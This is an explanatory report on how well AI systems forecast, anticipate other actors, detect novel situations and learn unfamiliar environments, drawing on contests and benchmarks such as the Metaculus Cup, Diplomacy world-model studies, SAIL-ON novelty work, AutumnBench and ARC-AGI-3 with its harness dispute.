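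Another objection is that entrants can see the current price for a market question, which is already a good forecast. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined ForecastBench's 527 entrants as of August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. The market questions therefore show that both can nearly match the market, but not that either adds information that the price lacks.

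The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest on a forecasting platform, open to people and machines. In September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning system alone and spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants earned more points for forecasts that were closer to the truth and stayed close for longer.

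Hindustan Times gives the order of finish but not the points, so the size of the win is unclear. It notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best. Small differences in rank may also mean little. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a separate tournament, held from January to April 2026, in which the leading AI systems scored between 13.2 and 18.9, a narrower spread than the average uncertainty range of about 8.5 points. Metaculus's selected professionals still beat the AI systems in that tournament. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that they also remained ahead of every individual system on Metaculus's leaderboard. It cautions against claims of superhuman forecasting based on past events, because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

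Even with these reservations, AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting firm, attributes this mainly to research capacity. A system can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, an AI system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. This capacity helps only once there is a question to research.

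### What the contests leave out

One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. To write this question, someone had to notice the outbreak, connect it with the ship, and see that its spread beyond the passengers was worth tracking, but a forecaster could answer it perfectly without doing any of this.

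AI forecasters come up with some questions themselves while answering one they are given. Cassi's system, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones and searches for information on each. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced models can also formulate their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the answers. This is a company's description, and the contests don't measure how well the models choose questions.

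Preparation also requires conditional forecasts. A robot deciding whether to leave early needs to predict what would happen if it did and if it did not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought that AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

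A correct conditional forecast can still mislead an agent about the effects of its actions. If lifts fail more often on hot days, and the robot carries ice on hot days, then a breakdown is more likely on days when the robot carries ice. Leaving the ice behind would not make a breakdown less likely. To study forecasts of cause and effect, researchers at the institute are using the strategy game Freeciv. They can load a saved game, change exactly one thing, and replay it many times to see what difference the change makes, which they can't do with a real event such as an election.

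Testing whether a system raises the right possibilities requires a different kind of score. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer start with recall, which here means whether the system had considered the future that actually occurred. However, a robot could achieve nearly perfect recall by listing ten thousand dangers before every trip, and nobody would read the list. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer therefore also count the resources that precautions use. A fair test would have to count needless warnings too.

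Amos-Binks and colleagues proposed such a test in the video game Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, in which a player explores a dungeon to retrieve an orb. The game has more than 600 kinds of monster, and death is permanent. It generates new levels for each game, so memorising a route doesn't help. Some of its 24 regions are full of poisonous creatures, and a player who enters without protection will probably die. The player is never asked to estimate the probability of meeting a snake, and has to think of poison before going in, while protection is still obtainable. In a fight, the player often can't predict which of many outcomes will follow, and does better to guard against the worst.

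The proposal included no results. Testing today's language models this way would also need care, because a model that had read players' guides would already know about the snakes. Measuring the ability in people isn't easy either. In *Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment*, Geden, Smith and colleagues (2019) found that earlier methods were either tied to one task or required a lot of resources to run, and developed their own assessment.

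### When other people also act

Many of the events worth anticipating are other people's decisions. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models can predict what happens in an "event world". In such a world, several actors make decisions, things can change while the agent does nothing, and the agent sees only a record of past events. A hospital corridor used by nurses, porters and visitors would be an example.

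Ni and colleagues used records of the board game Diplomacy and of trades on Polymarket, a prediction market. In Diplomacy, seven players write orders for their armies and fleets in secret, and all the orders take effect together. The study used games without negotiation, so players could not discuss their plans. It tested the models at four levels:

1. Predict the next state from the present one when every actor's next move is given.
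2. Make the same prediction when only the agent's own move is given.
3. Predict several steps ahead in a rollout, and predict the result of a move that the agent never made.
4. Help an agent choose its moves or learn to play.

The relation between the first two levels can be written as

P(o | h, a) = Σ P(b | h, a) × P(o | h, a, b),

where o is the outcome, h the history, a the agent's move and b a combination of moves by everyone else, with the sum running over all such combinations. At the first level, the model needs only the last factor, the result of known moves. At the second, it also needs the probability of each combination of moves.

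This made a large difference in Diplomacy. The table shows the share of boards that each method predicted exactly. Ni and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 20,000 examples for each of the two benchmarks but gave the GPT models only instructions.

| Method | All players' orders given | Only the agent's orders given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the records | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% |
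| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% |
| Assume every given order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% |
| Assume nothing changes | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Qwen3-8B did worst in the phases when units move and fight, where its score fell from 30.8 to 1.8 per cent, no better than assuming that the agent's orders succeed and everyone else stands still. Larger models and longer histories helped little. When Ni and colleagues had the model predict the other players' behaviour as well as the board, its overall score rose only from 20.8 to 22.9 per cent. The loss was smaller on Polymarket, where Qwen3-8B correctly predicted the direction of the price an hour later 65.5 per cent of the time with the other traders' orders and 60.2 per cent without them. One reason is that in many of these cases the agent had just placed a large order, which could itself move the price.

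Predicting the exact board is a strict test, because a model that guessed each of the six other players' orders correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently, would get all six right only about 26 per cent of the time. Some of the drop is also unavoidable, because the orders are secret and even an expert could not know them. Ni and colleagues compared the models with simple rules and statistical methods, not with people, so the drop alone does not establish a capability gap.

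The later levels give better evidence of a weakness, because a system that can't predict others' moves could still allow for its uncertainty. In some tests, Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders in ways that didn't affect the resulting board. Qwen3-8B wrongly predicted a difference in 59.6 per cent of these cases when it wasn't given the other players' orders, and in 29.4 per cent when it was. Ni and colleagues suggest that the model guesses different moves for the other players each time, and so mixes the effect of the agent's change with that of its inconsistent guesses.

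An agent that trusts such predictions chooses badly. Ni and colleagues let an agent propose up to ten sets of orders and pick the one with the best predicted result. When the smaller Qwen model, trained on 320,000 examples, received all the players' orders, its choices were nearly as good as those made with the game's real rules. Without the others' orders, the predicted gain kept rising as the agent considered more options, but the real gain barely changed. This can happen whenever an agent chooses the highest of several uncertain predictions, because the highest is often the one that overestimates most. Ni and colleagues recommend that agents consider a range of moves others might make instead of relying on one guess.

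The opponents in these games were copies of a fixed program trained to imitate human players. The program is deterministic, so its moves were predictable in principle, although the model had learned from people's games rather than the program's. People who adapt to the agent could be harder to predict. The imperfect model was still useful for training agents. An agent trained on 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined games met its goal in 53.5 per cent of games, compared with 54.0 per cent for an agent trained on 2,000 real games.

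### Predicting people from what they believe

An AI system can narrow down what people will do by representing what they believe and want. In a report on a symposium about anticipatory thinking, Amos-Binks describes Rabkina and colleagues' argument that agents need a theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states to others, to anticipate events when other agents are present. Suppose a nurse walks towards the broken lift. A model that tracks only positions and speeds will predict that she goes up in it, or perhaps stops at the doors. A model that also represents her belief that the lift works and her aim of reaching the fourth floor can predict that she will turn round when she sees the sign and head for the east wing, where the robot could ask her to use her badge.

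In August 2026, gen-ai.news' *World models that ignore human beliefs predict the wrong actions* described Mental World Modeling, a framework that adds such variables to a world model. With it, relatively weak language models predicted people's actions better than stronger models without it. If that holds up in other settings, what models represent may partly explain the limited benefit of larger models in Diplomacy. However, a player's intentions are much harder to infer from a few moves on a board than a nurse's are from her walk to a lift.

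According to the same account, the hardest part was modelling how physical and mental states change together. The sign changes what the nurse believes, which changes her route and therefore who is at the east lift when the robot arrives. An error about whether she has seen the sign would carry through to every later step.

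## Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

However well a system looks ahead, it will sometimes meet an event that its model leaves out. The hospital robot's model has no state for a broken lift, and the robot will keep planning with that model until it notices that something is wrong.

Researchers in open-world AI, the study of agents whose surroundings can change in ways their designers did not anticipate, usually divide the response to novelty into three steps. The agent detects a novelty, characterises it by working out what has changed, and accommodates it by changing its behaviour. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* illustrates the steps with a robot that greets hotel guests by name. When the robot sees an unknown face, it has detected a novelty but can't yet respond sensibly, because the stranger may be a guest or a policeman. If the stranger has luggage,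 the robot asks for a name and takes pictures to learn from. Otherwise it does nothing, because the stranger is irrelevant to its job.

Characterisation requires much prior knowledge, since the robot can describe a new thing only in terms it already has. When it has no suitable description, it needs a default response. A self-driving car facing an unknown object, for example, slows down by default.

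An agent could avoid the need to detect novelty by learning continually, in effect treating the world as always new. Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* that such an agent may never settle on a good policy, and that new learning can erase what it already knew.

### Novelty as a violated assumption

Much of the vocabulary comes from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. According to *NovPhy*, SAIL-ON defines novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the external world. The hospital robot's map explicitly links the ground floor to the fourth by lift, but the robot's plans also depend on the implicit assumption that the lift responds to anyone who presses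 the button. Implicit assumptions are hard to check in advance because nobody has listed them.

A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels by what changes. *NovPhy* has an example of each level in a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act for themselves | A pig or block has a new colour |
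| Agents | Things that act towards a goal | A fan appears and blows objects to the right |
| Actions | What another agent does | A familiar upward air current gets stronger |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Round wooden objects become magnetic |
| Relations | Fixed relations between things | The slingshot is on the right instead of the left |
| Environments | Conditions that apply everywhere | Gravity pulls upwards |
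| Goals | What another agent aims at | The air current pushes down instead of up |
| Events | Sequences of changes | A storm begins once the first bird is dead |

The boundaries are not sharp. The game's designers treat the air current as an agent with a goal, but its reversal could equally count as a changed action.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, by Boult and colleagues, classifies novelties by where they appear (the world, the agent's observations or the agent's internal state) instead of by kind. If a technician sets the east lift to require a badge, the world changes at once, but the robot's observations stay the same until it calls that lift. Its internal state may not change even then if it records the refusal as an ordinary delay.

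In an experiment, changing the world does not necessarily give the agent anything to detect. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mirror-reversed floor plan, which is novel to an agent that navigates from a stored layout but perhaps not to one that measures the distances around it with a laser scanner.

### Surprise and the alarm threshold

The basic detector uses a world model's predictions. If the model gave an observation o the probability p(o), the surprise of that observation is −log p(o). With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits, so an observation with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. The detector raises an alarm when the surprise reaches a chosen threshold.

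Suppose a working lift has an even chance of arriving in each minute the robot waits. The probability that it still hasn't come after k minutes is 1/2ᵏ, so the surprise is k bits. With a threshold of 5 bits, the robot flags a possible breakdown after five minutes, but it also does so on one in 32 calls to a working lift. At 50 calls a day, that is about three false alarms every two days. A threshold of 10 bits reduces this to about one false alarm every three weeks, but the robot then waits ten minutes before flagging a broken lift.

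Calculating p(o) for a camera image is difficult, so many detectors use a substitute. *AI Autonomy* describes a novelty score based on an input's distance from the nearest known class. Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images should reconstruct unfamiliar ones less accurately, so its reconstruction error can serve as the novelty score.

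### The cost of false alarms

When novelty is rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate detector can be false. If 100 of 10,000 episodes are novel, a detector that catches 95 per cent of the novel ones and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest will produce 95 true alarms and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones. Only about 16 per cent of its alarms are right. If a robot called a technician at each alarm, about five visits out of six would be unnecessary.

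Catching every novel episode would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 17 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 66 per cent.

Detectors tested on *NovelCraft* did much worse than this imaginary one. The data set contains images recorded by an agent building a pogo stick in a modified version of Minecraft, with unfamiliar objects such as jukeboxes added to some episodes. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 95 per cent of novel images, even the best of five detectors raised a false alarm on 78 per cent of ordinary ones.

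Novel images made up a quarter of the weighted test set, so a detector that flagged every image would have had 25 per cent of its alarms correct. For the five detectors tested, 25 to 29 per cent of alarms were correct. If only one image in 100 had been novel, about 1 per cent of the best detector's alarms would have been correct. When the threshold was strict enough to make 80 per cent of alarms correct, every detector caught less than 3 per cent of the novel images.

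Novelty is hard to detect in these images because the new object may fill only 1 per cent of the picture. In a separate test, the researchers judged whole episodes and combined the images with a written record of the game's state. When they required 95 per cent of alarms to be right, the best combined detector caught 75 per cent of novel episodes, against 66 per cent for images alone and 5 per cent for the record alone. However, most episodes in this test were novel, which makes it much easier for an alarm to be right.

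### Why surprise is not enough

A broken display in the hospital corridor shows 100 cells that flicker between black and white at random. Each pattern has a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the robot's detector registers 100 bits of surprise every time it observes the display, even though the display has been flickering for weeks. One remedy is to subtract the average surprise that the model predicts for this display, which is also 100 bits.

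This doesn't solve the problem of relevance, because a new painting on the wall would still trigger the alarm. Goel and colleagues use the term nuisance novelty for a change that has no effect on an agent's task. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that an agent should focus on novelties that could affect its task, so a self-driving car would watch for strange objects on the road and ignore those in shop windows. This works when relevance is obvious in advance, but a robot that can't read a new notice beside the lift may mistake it for decoration.

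A rare event, such as a royal flush, is surprising without being novel. A rule can also change without producing any surprising observation. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) discusses changes to the dice in Monopoly. If someone swaps a six-sided die for an eight-sided one, the first 7 or 8 reveals the change, on average after four rolls. A die numbered only from 1 to 5 never shows an unfamiliar number, so the evidence is the absence of sixes. With a fair die, the chance of rolling no sixes falls below 1 per cent only after 26 rolls. An agent therefore has to track the distribution of results over time, and it may lose the game before it has enough evidence.

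### Working out what has changed

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports a fuller test of all three steps, also in Monopoly. The agent stores the rules as logical statements and compares the board it predicts with the board it sees. Suppose a player with $500 pays the $50 fine to leave jail. The agent predicts that the player will have $450, but observes $477.

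To work out what changed, the agent removes the fine from its rules and tries every value from $1 to $500. Only $23 reproduces the observation, so it records $23 as the new fine. It then plans with the corrected rules, using short rollouts to limit the damage in case it has misidentified the change.

An outside team tested a faster version of the agent on more than 60 changes that its developers had not seen, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each. The changes covered actions, interactions and relations, each at three levels of difficulty. The agent detected every change in eight of these nine groups and 80 per cent in the ninth, with no false alarms. In the developers' own tests, the agent won 89.6 per cent of games with changes to interactions, and 72.5 per cent when they switched off its novelty handling.

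There were no false alarms in large part because the rules of Monopoly determine the result exactly once the dice have landed, so any mismatch is a real change. A robot with a camera can't be as sure that a mismatch is real. The testers also introduced only one change per tournament, to avoid ambiguity. If a player could also receive a $27 refund on leaving jail, a balance of $477 could result from either a reduced fine or the old fine with a refund.

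### Changes the agent never meets

Thai and colleagues' agent missed only relation novelties in the hardest group. Some rules have a visible effect only after a particular move. For example, a new rule about building houses evenly might apply only to a player who owns all the green properties, which are expensive. An agent that never acquires the set can play the whole tournament without seeing any sign that the rule exists.

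Balloch and colleagues found a similar failure in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, when they compared it with their own agent, WorldCloner. WorldCloner combines a learned policy with a world model made of explicit rules. Each rule states when an action has a certain effect, such as "with the yellow key, in front of the locked door, unlocking opens the door". The agent builds these rules from experience before the change. If a rule then predicts wrongly twice in a row, WorldCloner flags a change and starts learning again.

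WorldCloner can correct a rule after one new observation. If the yellow key no longer works, it deletes the old rule, so the door stays shut in its rollouts. It then retrains its policy on 60 per cent real experience and 40 per cent rollouts until the agent stops taking the yellow key to the door and finds the blue one by exploring.

The comparison also included PPO, a standard learning method with no world model. The environments were grid worlds of 8 by 8 squares. The table shows how many steps in the changed world each agent needed to recover, averaged over three runs.

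| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |

When the lava became harmless, it offered a shortcut to the goal, but DreamerV2 did not find it in 2.5 million steps. DreamerV2 trains its policy entirely in rollouts from its world model, where the lava was still deadly, so the policy kept taking the long route. That route still worked, so nothing the agent observed contradicted its model. PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut because their policies still varied a little at random, but they took more than 25,000 steps to react.

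The first two rows also show that noticing a change may be a small part of adapting to it. WorldCloner could correct a rule after one observation, but its policy still needed around a million steps to recover. Its rule learner also received the type, colour and position of every object directly, an advantage a robot would lack. The smaller gaps in the table are unreliable because there were only three runs and their results varied widely.

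Helpful changes are especially easy to miss. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, the agent had to follow a 13-step recipe for a pogo stick, and the researchers added a chest containing all the ingredients. A planning agent based on RAPid-Learn ignored the chest. It looks for novelty only when a planned action fails, and its old plan still worked. Agents that learned by trial and error became slightly faster.

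Goel and colleagues conclude that the chest was not a novelty for the planning agent. This seems to conflict with their own definition, which counts as novel anything the agent has not experienced and cannot derive from what it knows. The hospital robot could make the same mistake. If it learns to avoid the east lift because it requires a badge, and the hospital later drops the requirement, the robot will keep taking the longer route.

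### People against agents

*NovPhy* compared 11 programs with 47 people, most of whom had played Angry Birds rarely or never. The researchers applied each of the eight changes in the table of SAIL-ON levels to five kinds of physical task, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig, which made 40 combinations. Each trial began with normal tasks and switched to changed ones without warning.

A trial counted as correctly detected if the player reported a novelty after the switch and not before. People managed this in 96 per cent of trials, nearly always on the first changed task. The researchers measured detection for only four of the programs, three with hand-written strategies and one that fired at random. The best, Datalab, detected the novelty in about 45 per cent of trials and took about eight tasks. These programs detected novelty from a fall in their success rate, whereas a person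 could see that the slingshot had moved.

The comparison was not quite fair. People played one to four normal tasks before the switch and the programs played up to 40, which gave the programs many more chances to spoil a trial with a false alarm. A detector with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each normal task would complete four tasks without a false alarm 81 per cent of the time, but 40 tasks only 13 per cent of the time. The difference in the number of normal tasks less easily explains the difference in delay.

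People also coped better with most changes. With gravity reversed, they passed 92 per cent of their later tasks, while the best program, which fired at random, passed at most 3 per cent. With the slingshot on the right, people passed 97 per cent and the programs passed none. This was partly because the aiming tool that the researchers supplied worked only under normal conditions. The learning programs that coped best with other changes still relied on this tool, so they couldn't adjust their aim to either change.

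With the magnetic objects, two learning programs did slightly better than people, passing 75 and 72 per cent of later tasks compared with 69 per cent. However, the programs had 40 tasks to adapt in and people had four, and the researchers told the learning programs when the change had happened.

People didn't always need to notice a change to handle it. When a stronger air current required only a slightly different angle, people who hadn't reported a change did as well as those who had.

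### Language-model agents

These experiments date from 2021 to 2024. They tested small learning agents and hand-written programs, so their scores do not show how well current language-model agents notice novelty.

Detecting novelty is in one respect easier for a language model, because it already calculates a probability for every piece of text, and less probable text can be scored as more surprising. But this score reflects unusual wording as well as unusual facts. "The lift is indisposed" may score higher than "The lift requires a badge", even if a robot using the model already has information about the breakdown and none about the badge. When a model has been trained on a large part of the internet, a test designer also can't easily be sure that a supposedly new rule was absent from the training data.

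Ko and colleagues' research agent and WorldEvolver, Zhang and colleagues' agent for text games, both have confidence scores that serve as simple detectors of unfamiliar situations. Ko and colleagues tested theirs only on tasks the model had trained on, so the experiment did not show whether its confidence would fall on an unfamiliar kind of task, where a drop would matter most.

WorldEvolver also checks each prediction against what happens. This can catch an error that the confidence score missed, but only after the agent has acted.

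## Learning how an unfamiliar environment works

After an agent notices a change in its environment, it still has to learn how the environment now works. WorldCloner took far longer to do this than to notice the change. An agent can shorten the process by taking some actions in order to learn from their results.

### Choosing an informative experiment

Suppose the hospital robot watches a nurse use the east lift. She holds her badge against the reader and presses the button for several seconds, and the doors open. The lift may respond only to the badge, only to the long press, only to both together, or to either one. The robot has no reason to favour any of these four rules, so it gives each a probability of 1/4.

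1. It lists the rules that could be true, with a probability for each.
2. It works out what each rule predicts for every action it could take.
3. It takes the action whose result should separate the rules best.
4. It raises the probability of the rules that predicted the result, lowers the others, and returns to step 2.

The robot can narrow down the four rules by trying a short press with a borrowed badge. The doors will open under the two rules where the badge alone is enough, and stay shut under the other two. Copying the nurse exactly would teach the robot nothing, because the doors would open under all four rules.

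The usual measure of an experiment's value is its expected information gain, the average amount by which the result will reduce the agent's uncertainty. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for a set of rules with probabilities p is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

measured in bits. The expected information gain of an action is then

H(before) − Σ P(o) × H(after o),

where the sum runs over the possible results o.

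Four equally likely rules have an entropy of 2 bits. Any outcome of the badge test leaves two equally likely rules, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the test provides 1 bit of information. A long press without the badge then provides the other bit and identifies the correct rule.

Suppose the robot instead asks the nurse whether it needs both the badge and the long press. Only one of the four rules gives the answer "yes", so the robot has a 1/4 chance of being left with no uncertainty and a 3/4 chance of being left with three rules, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the question yields only 0.81 bits. The advantage of halving the list grows with the number of rules. With 1,024 equally likely rules, an agent that can halve the list with every test needs 10 tests, while one that checks the rules one at a time needs about 512 on average.

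Information gain also explains why the robot should not study the flickering display in the corridor. Every pattern on it is very surprising, but each is equally likely under all four rules about the lift, so watching the display gives the robot 0 bits of information about the lift.

A test provides less information when its results are unreliable. If the lift gives the wrong response one time in ten, the badge test yields only 0.53 bits. When the doors open, the two rules that predicted this have a combined probability of 90 per cent instead of 100, so it makes sense to repeat the test.

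The calculation covers only the rules on the list. Suppose the lift opens for anyone during visiting hours, and the robot runs both tests then. Both succeed, and the robot concludes with certainty that either a badge or a long press is enough. A short press without a badge would have exposed the mistake. But under all four rules it should fail, so its expected information gain was zero and the robot had no reason to try it.

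### Resets and waiting as experiments

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied how well AI systems choose experiments, using a procedure called WorldTest. An agent first explores an environment without any goal or reward, for as long as it chooses, and may reset the environment to its starting state at any time. It then takes a test in a modified version of the environment. The agent can represent what it has learned in any form, because the score depends only on what it does in the test.

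AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 squares by 16, including simulations of growing plants and sandcastles and a version of the strategy game Nim. Chance plays a part in 17 of them. Each world comes with three kinds of test:

- Prediction. The agent sees a sequence of pictures with parts hidden, and picks the missing part of the last picture from six options.
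- Change detection. One of the rules changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to report when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for a premature one.
- Planning. The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, this time without resets.

The agent learns in advance which kind of test it will face, but not the details.

Warrier and colleagues gave these problems to 517 people and to five language models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a Qwen3 model. People did better than the models in every environment and on every kind of test. Twenty people attempted each problem, while each model had one attempt. Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile human score, roughly that of the fourth-best person, because many online participants make little effort. An ordinary participant would therefore have led the models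 by less than the published results suggest.

People also explored differently from the models. They used resets in all 43 environments, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of them. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before it. The overlap between their actions before and after a reset was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Careful experimenters work the same way, because an agent that returns to the same starting point and changes only one action can attribute any difference in the result to that action, provided chance plays no part.

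Waiting can be an experiment too. If a plant in one of the grid worlds grows after the agent clicks on it, the agent has to leave the plant alone and see whether it grows anyway to find out whether the click made it grow. Resets and waiting each made up 12.5 per cent of the distinct actions that people used, but less than 7 per cent combined for every model. These percentages exaggerate the difference in two ways. Clicks on different squares count as distinct actions, so a model that clicks all over the grid lowers its share of resets even if it resets often. The people's version of the game also kept running when they did nothing, so they waited whenever they stopped to think, whereas a model had to choose to wait. The models' written reasoning is better evidence that they undervalued resets and waiting, because in it they focused on clicks and key presses as sources of information.

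In the prediction tests, models also sometimes recognised that what they saw contradicted the rules they had inferred earlier, but still based their answer on those rules. They did this even though they had their full history of observations and actions in front of them. In the lift example, this would be like seeing a badge fail to open the doors and still planning to borrow one.

Warrier and colleagues caution that they have not shown that resets cause better learning, which would require an experiment that controls how often an agent resets. They also found that scores rose steadily with model cost in 25 environments but not in the other 18, which they interpret as a sign that more computing power would not be enough. That conclusion is uncertain because they compared five different models instead of giving one model more computing power.

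### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a larger test in March 2026, a set of games that come with no instructions. The foundation tests progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its two earlier benchmarks showed the test-taker a few examples of a rule, but in ARC-AGI-3 the agent has to produce its own evidence by acting and work out what counts as winning.

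In ARC-AGI-3, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes between its moves, so the benchmark, unlike AutumnBench, doesn't test whether an agent learns by waiting. The games rely only on basic ideas that people acquire early in life, for example that objects persist and collide and that some of them pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy, to show the player how the game responds, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

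To keep systems from winning by luck, the designers had a program make up to a million random moves in each game and required that it not complete any level after the first. The 25 public games serve only as a demonstration. The two private sets, of 55 games each, are harder and use mostly different rules. ARC Prize uses one of the private sets to test commercial models.

The score measures how many actions an agent needs compared with people. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the agent needs a, it scores

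(h/a)²,

with h/a counting for at most 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Thinking is free, since only actions that affect the game count. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5, and a level the agent never completes scores zero. An agent that matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25 per cent. The final result is the average over all games.

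ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but not everyone can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them completed every level at the first attempt. The value of h for a level comes only from people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but one would expect a score well below 100 per cent if many people fail to finish.

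When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's revised April paper. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, a figure also cited by Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. As of early October, this still appears to be the highest score on the interface ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies.

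Earlier programs had made some progress with much simpler methods. StochasticGoose won a preview contest in summer 2025, scoring 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It used a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, and explored widely to find a winning combination. The scoring system is meant to penalise this kind of search.

Leading AI models tend either to fail a game or, once they have worked out its rules, to solve it in about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. Astra tracked the rules in a compact notation that it invented for each game. In one game, it wrote its plan as a short list of mechanisms to extend or retract, with the target length for each.

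### The harness dispute

ARC Prize recorded two scores for Astra on the same private games on the same day: 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

The disagreement had started before Astra. ARC Prize decided to give every model the same simple interface, with no tools or hints about strategy, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence instead of the work of whoever built the harness. The foundation had evidence for this concern. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. On a version of another game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent with the harness and zero without it. On yet another game, it scored zero both ways, because the strategies people had built into the harness suited only some games.

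In July, OpenAI objected that the simple interface was distorting the results. Current language models write out private reasoning before they reply. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest part. OpenAI's harness instead kept the reasoning and, when the conversation grew too long, replaced it with a summary, a method called compaction. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model generated about a sixth as much text.

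ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows Astra's scores on the private games at different reasoning settings.

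| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same comparison. Astra can evidently learn the games, and much of its difficulty on the Standard harness comes from having to decide what to write down.

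The 62.7 per cent therefore measures how well Astra learns when it has to manage its own notes through the same interface as every other model, so it is the right figure for comparisons between models or over time. The 99.9 per cent measures how well Astra learns with its usual memory system, which is more relevant to anyone who wants to know what the product can do. The Next Web points out that news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

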